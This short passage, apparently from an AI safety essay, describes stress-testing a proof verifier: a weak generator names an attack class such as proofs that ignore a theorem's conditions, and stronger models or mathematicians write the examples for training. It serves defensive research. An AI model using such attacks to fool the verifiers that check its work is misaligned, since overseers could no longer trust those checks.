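Sometimes the only reason an attacker can't write the input is that it is too weak. A small generator might fail to write a convincing misuse of a theorem but still name "proofs that ignore a theorem's conditions" as a class worth testing. A stronger model or a mathematician could then write the examples, and the developer could add them to the ordinary training loop without predicting the verifier's behaviour from its internals.
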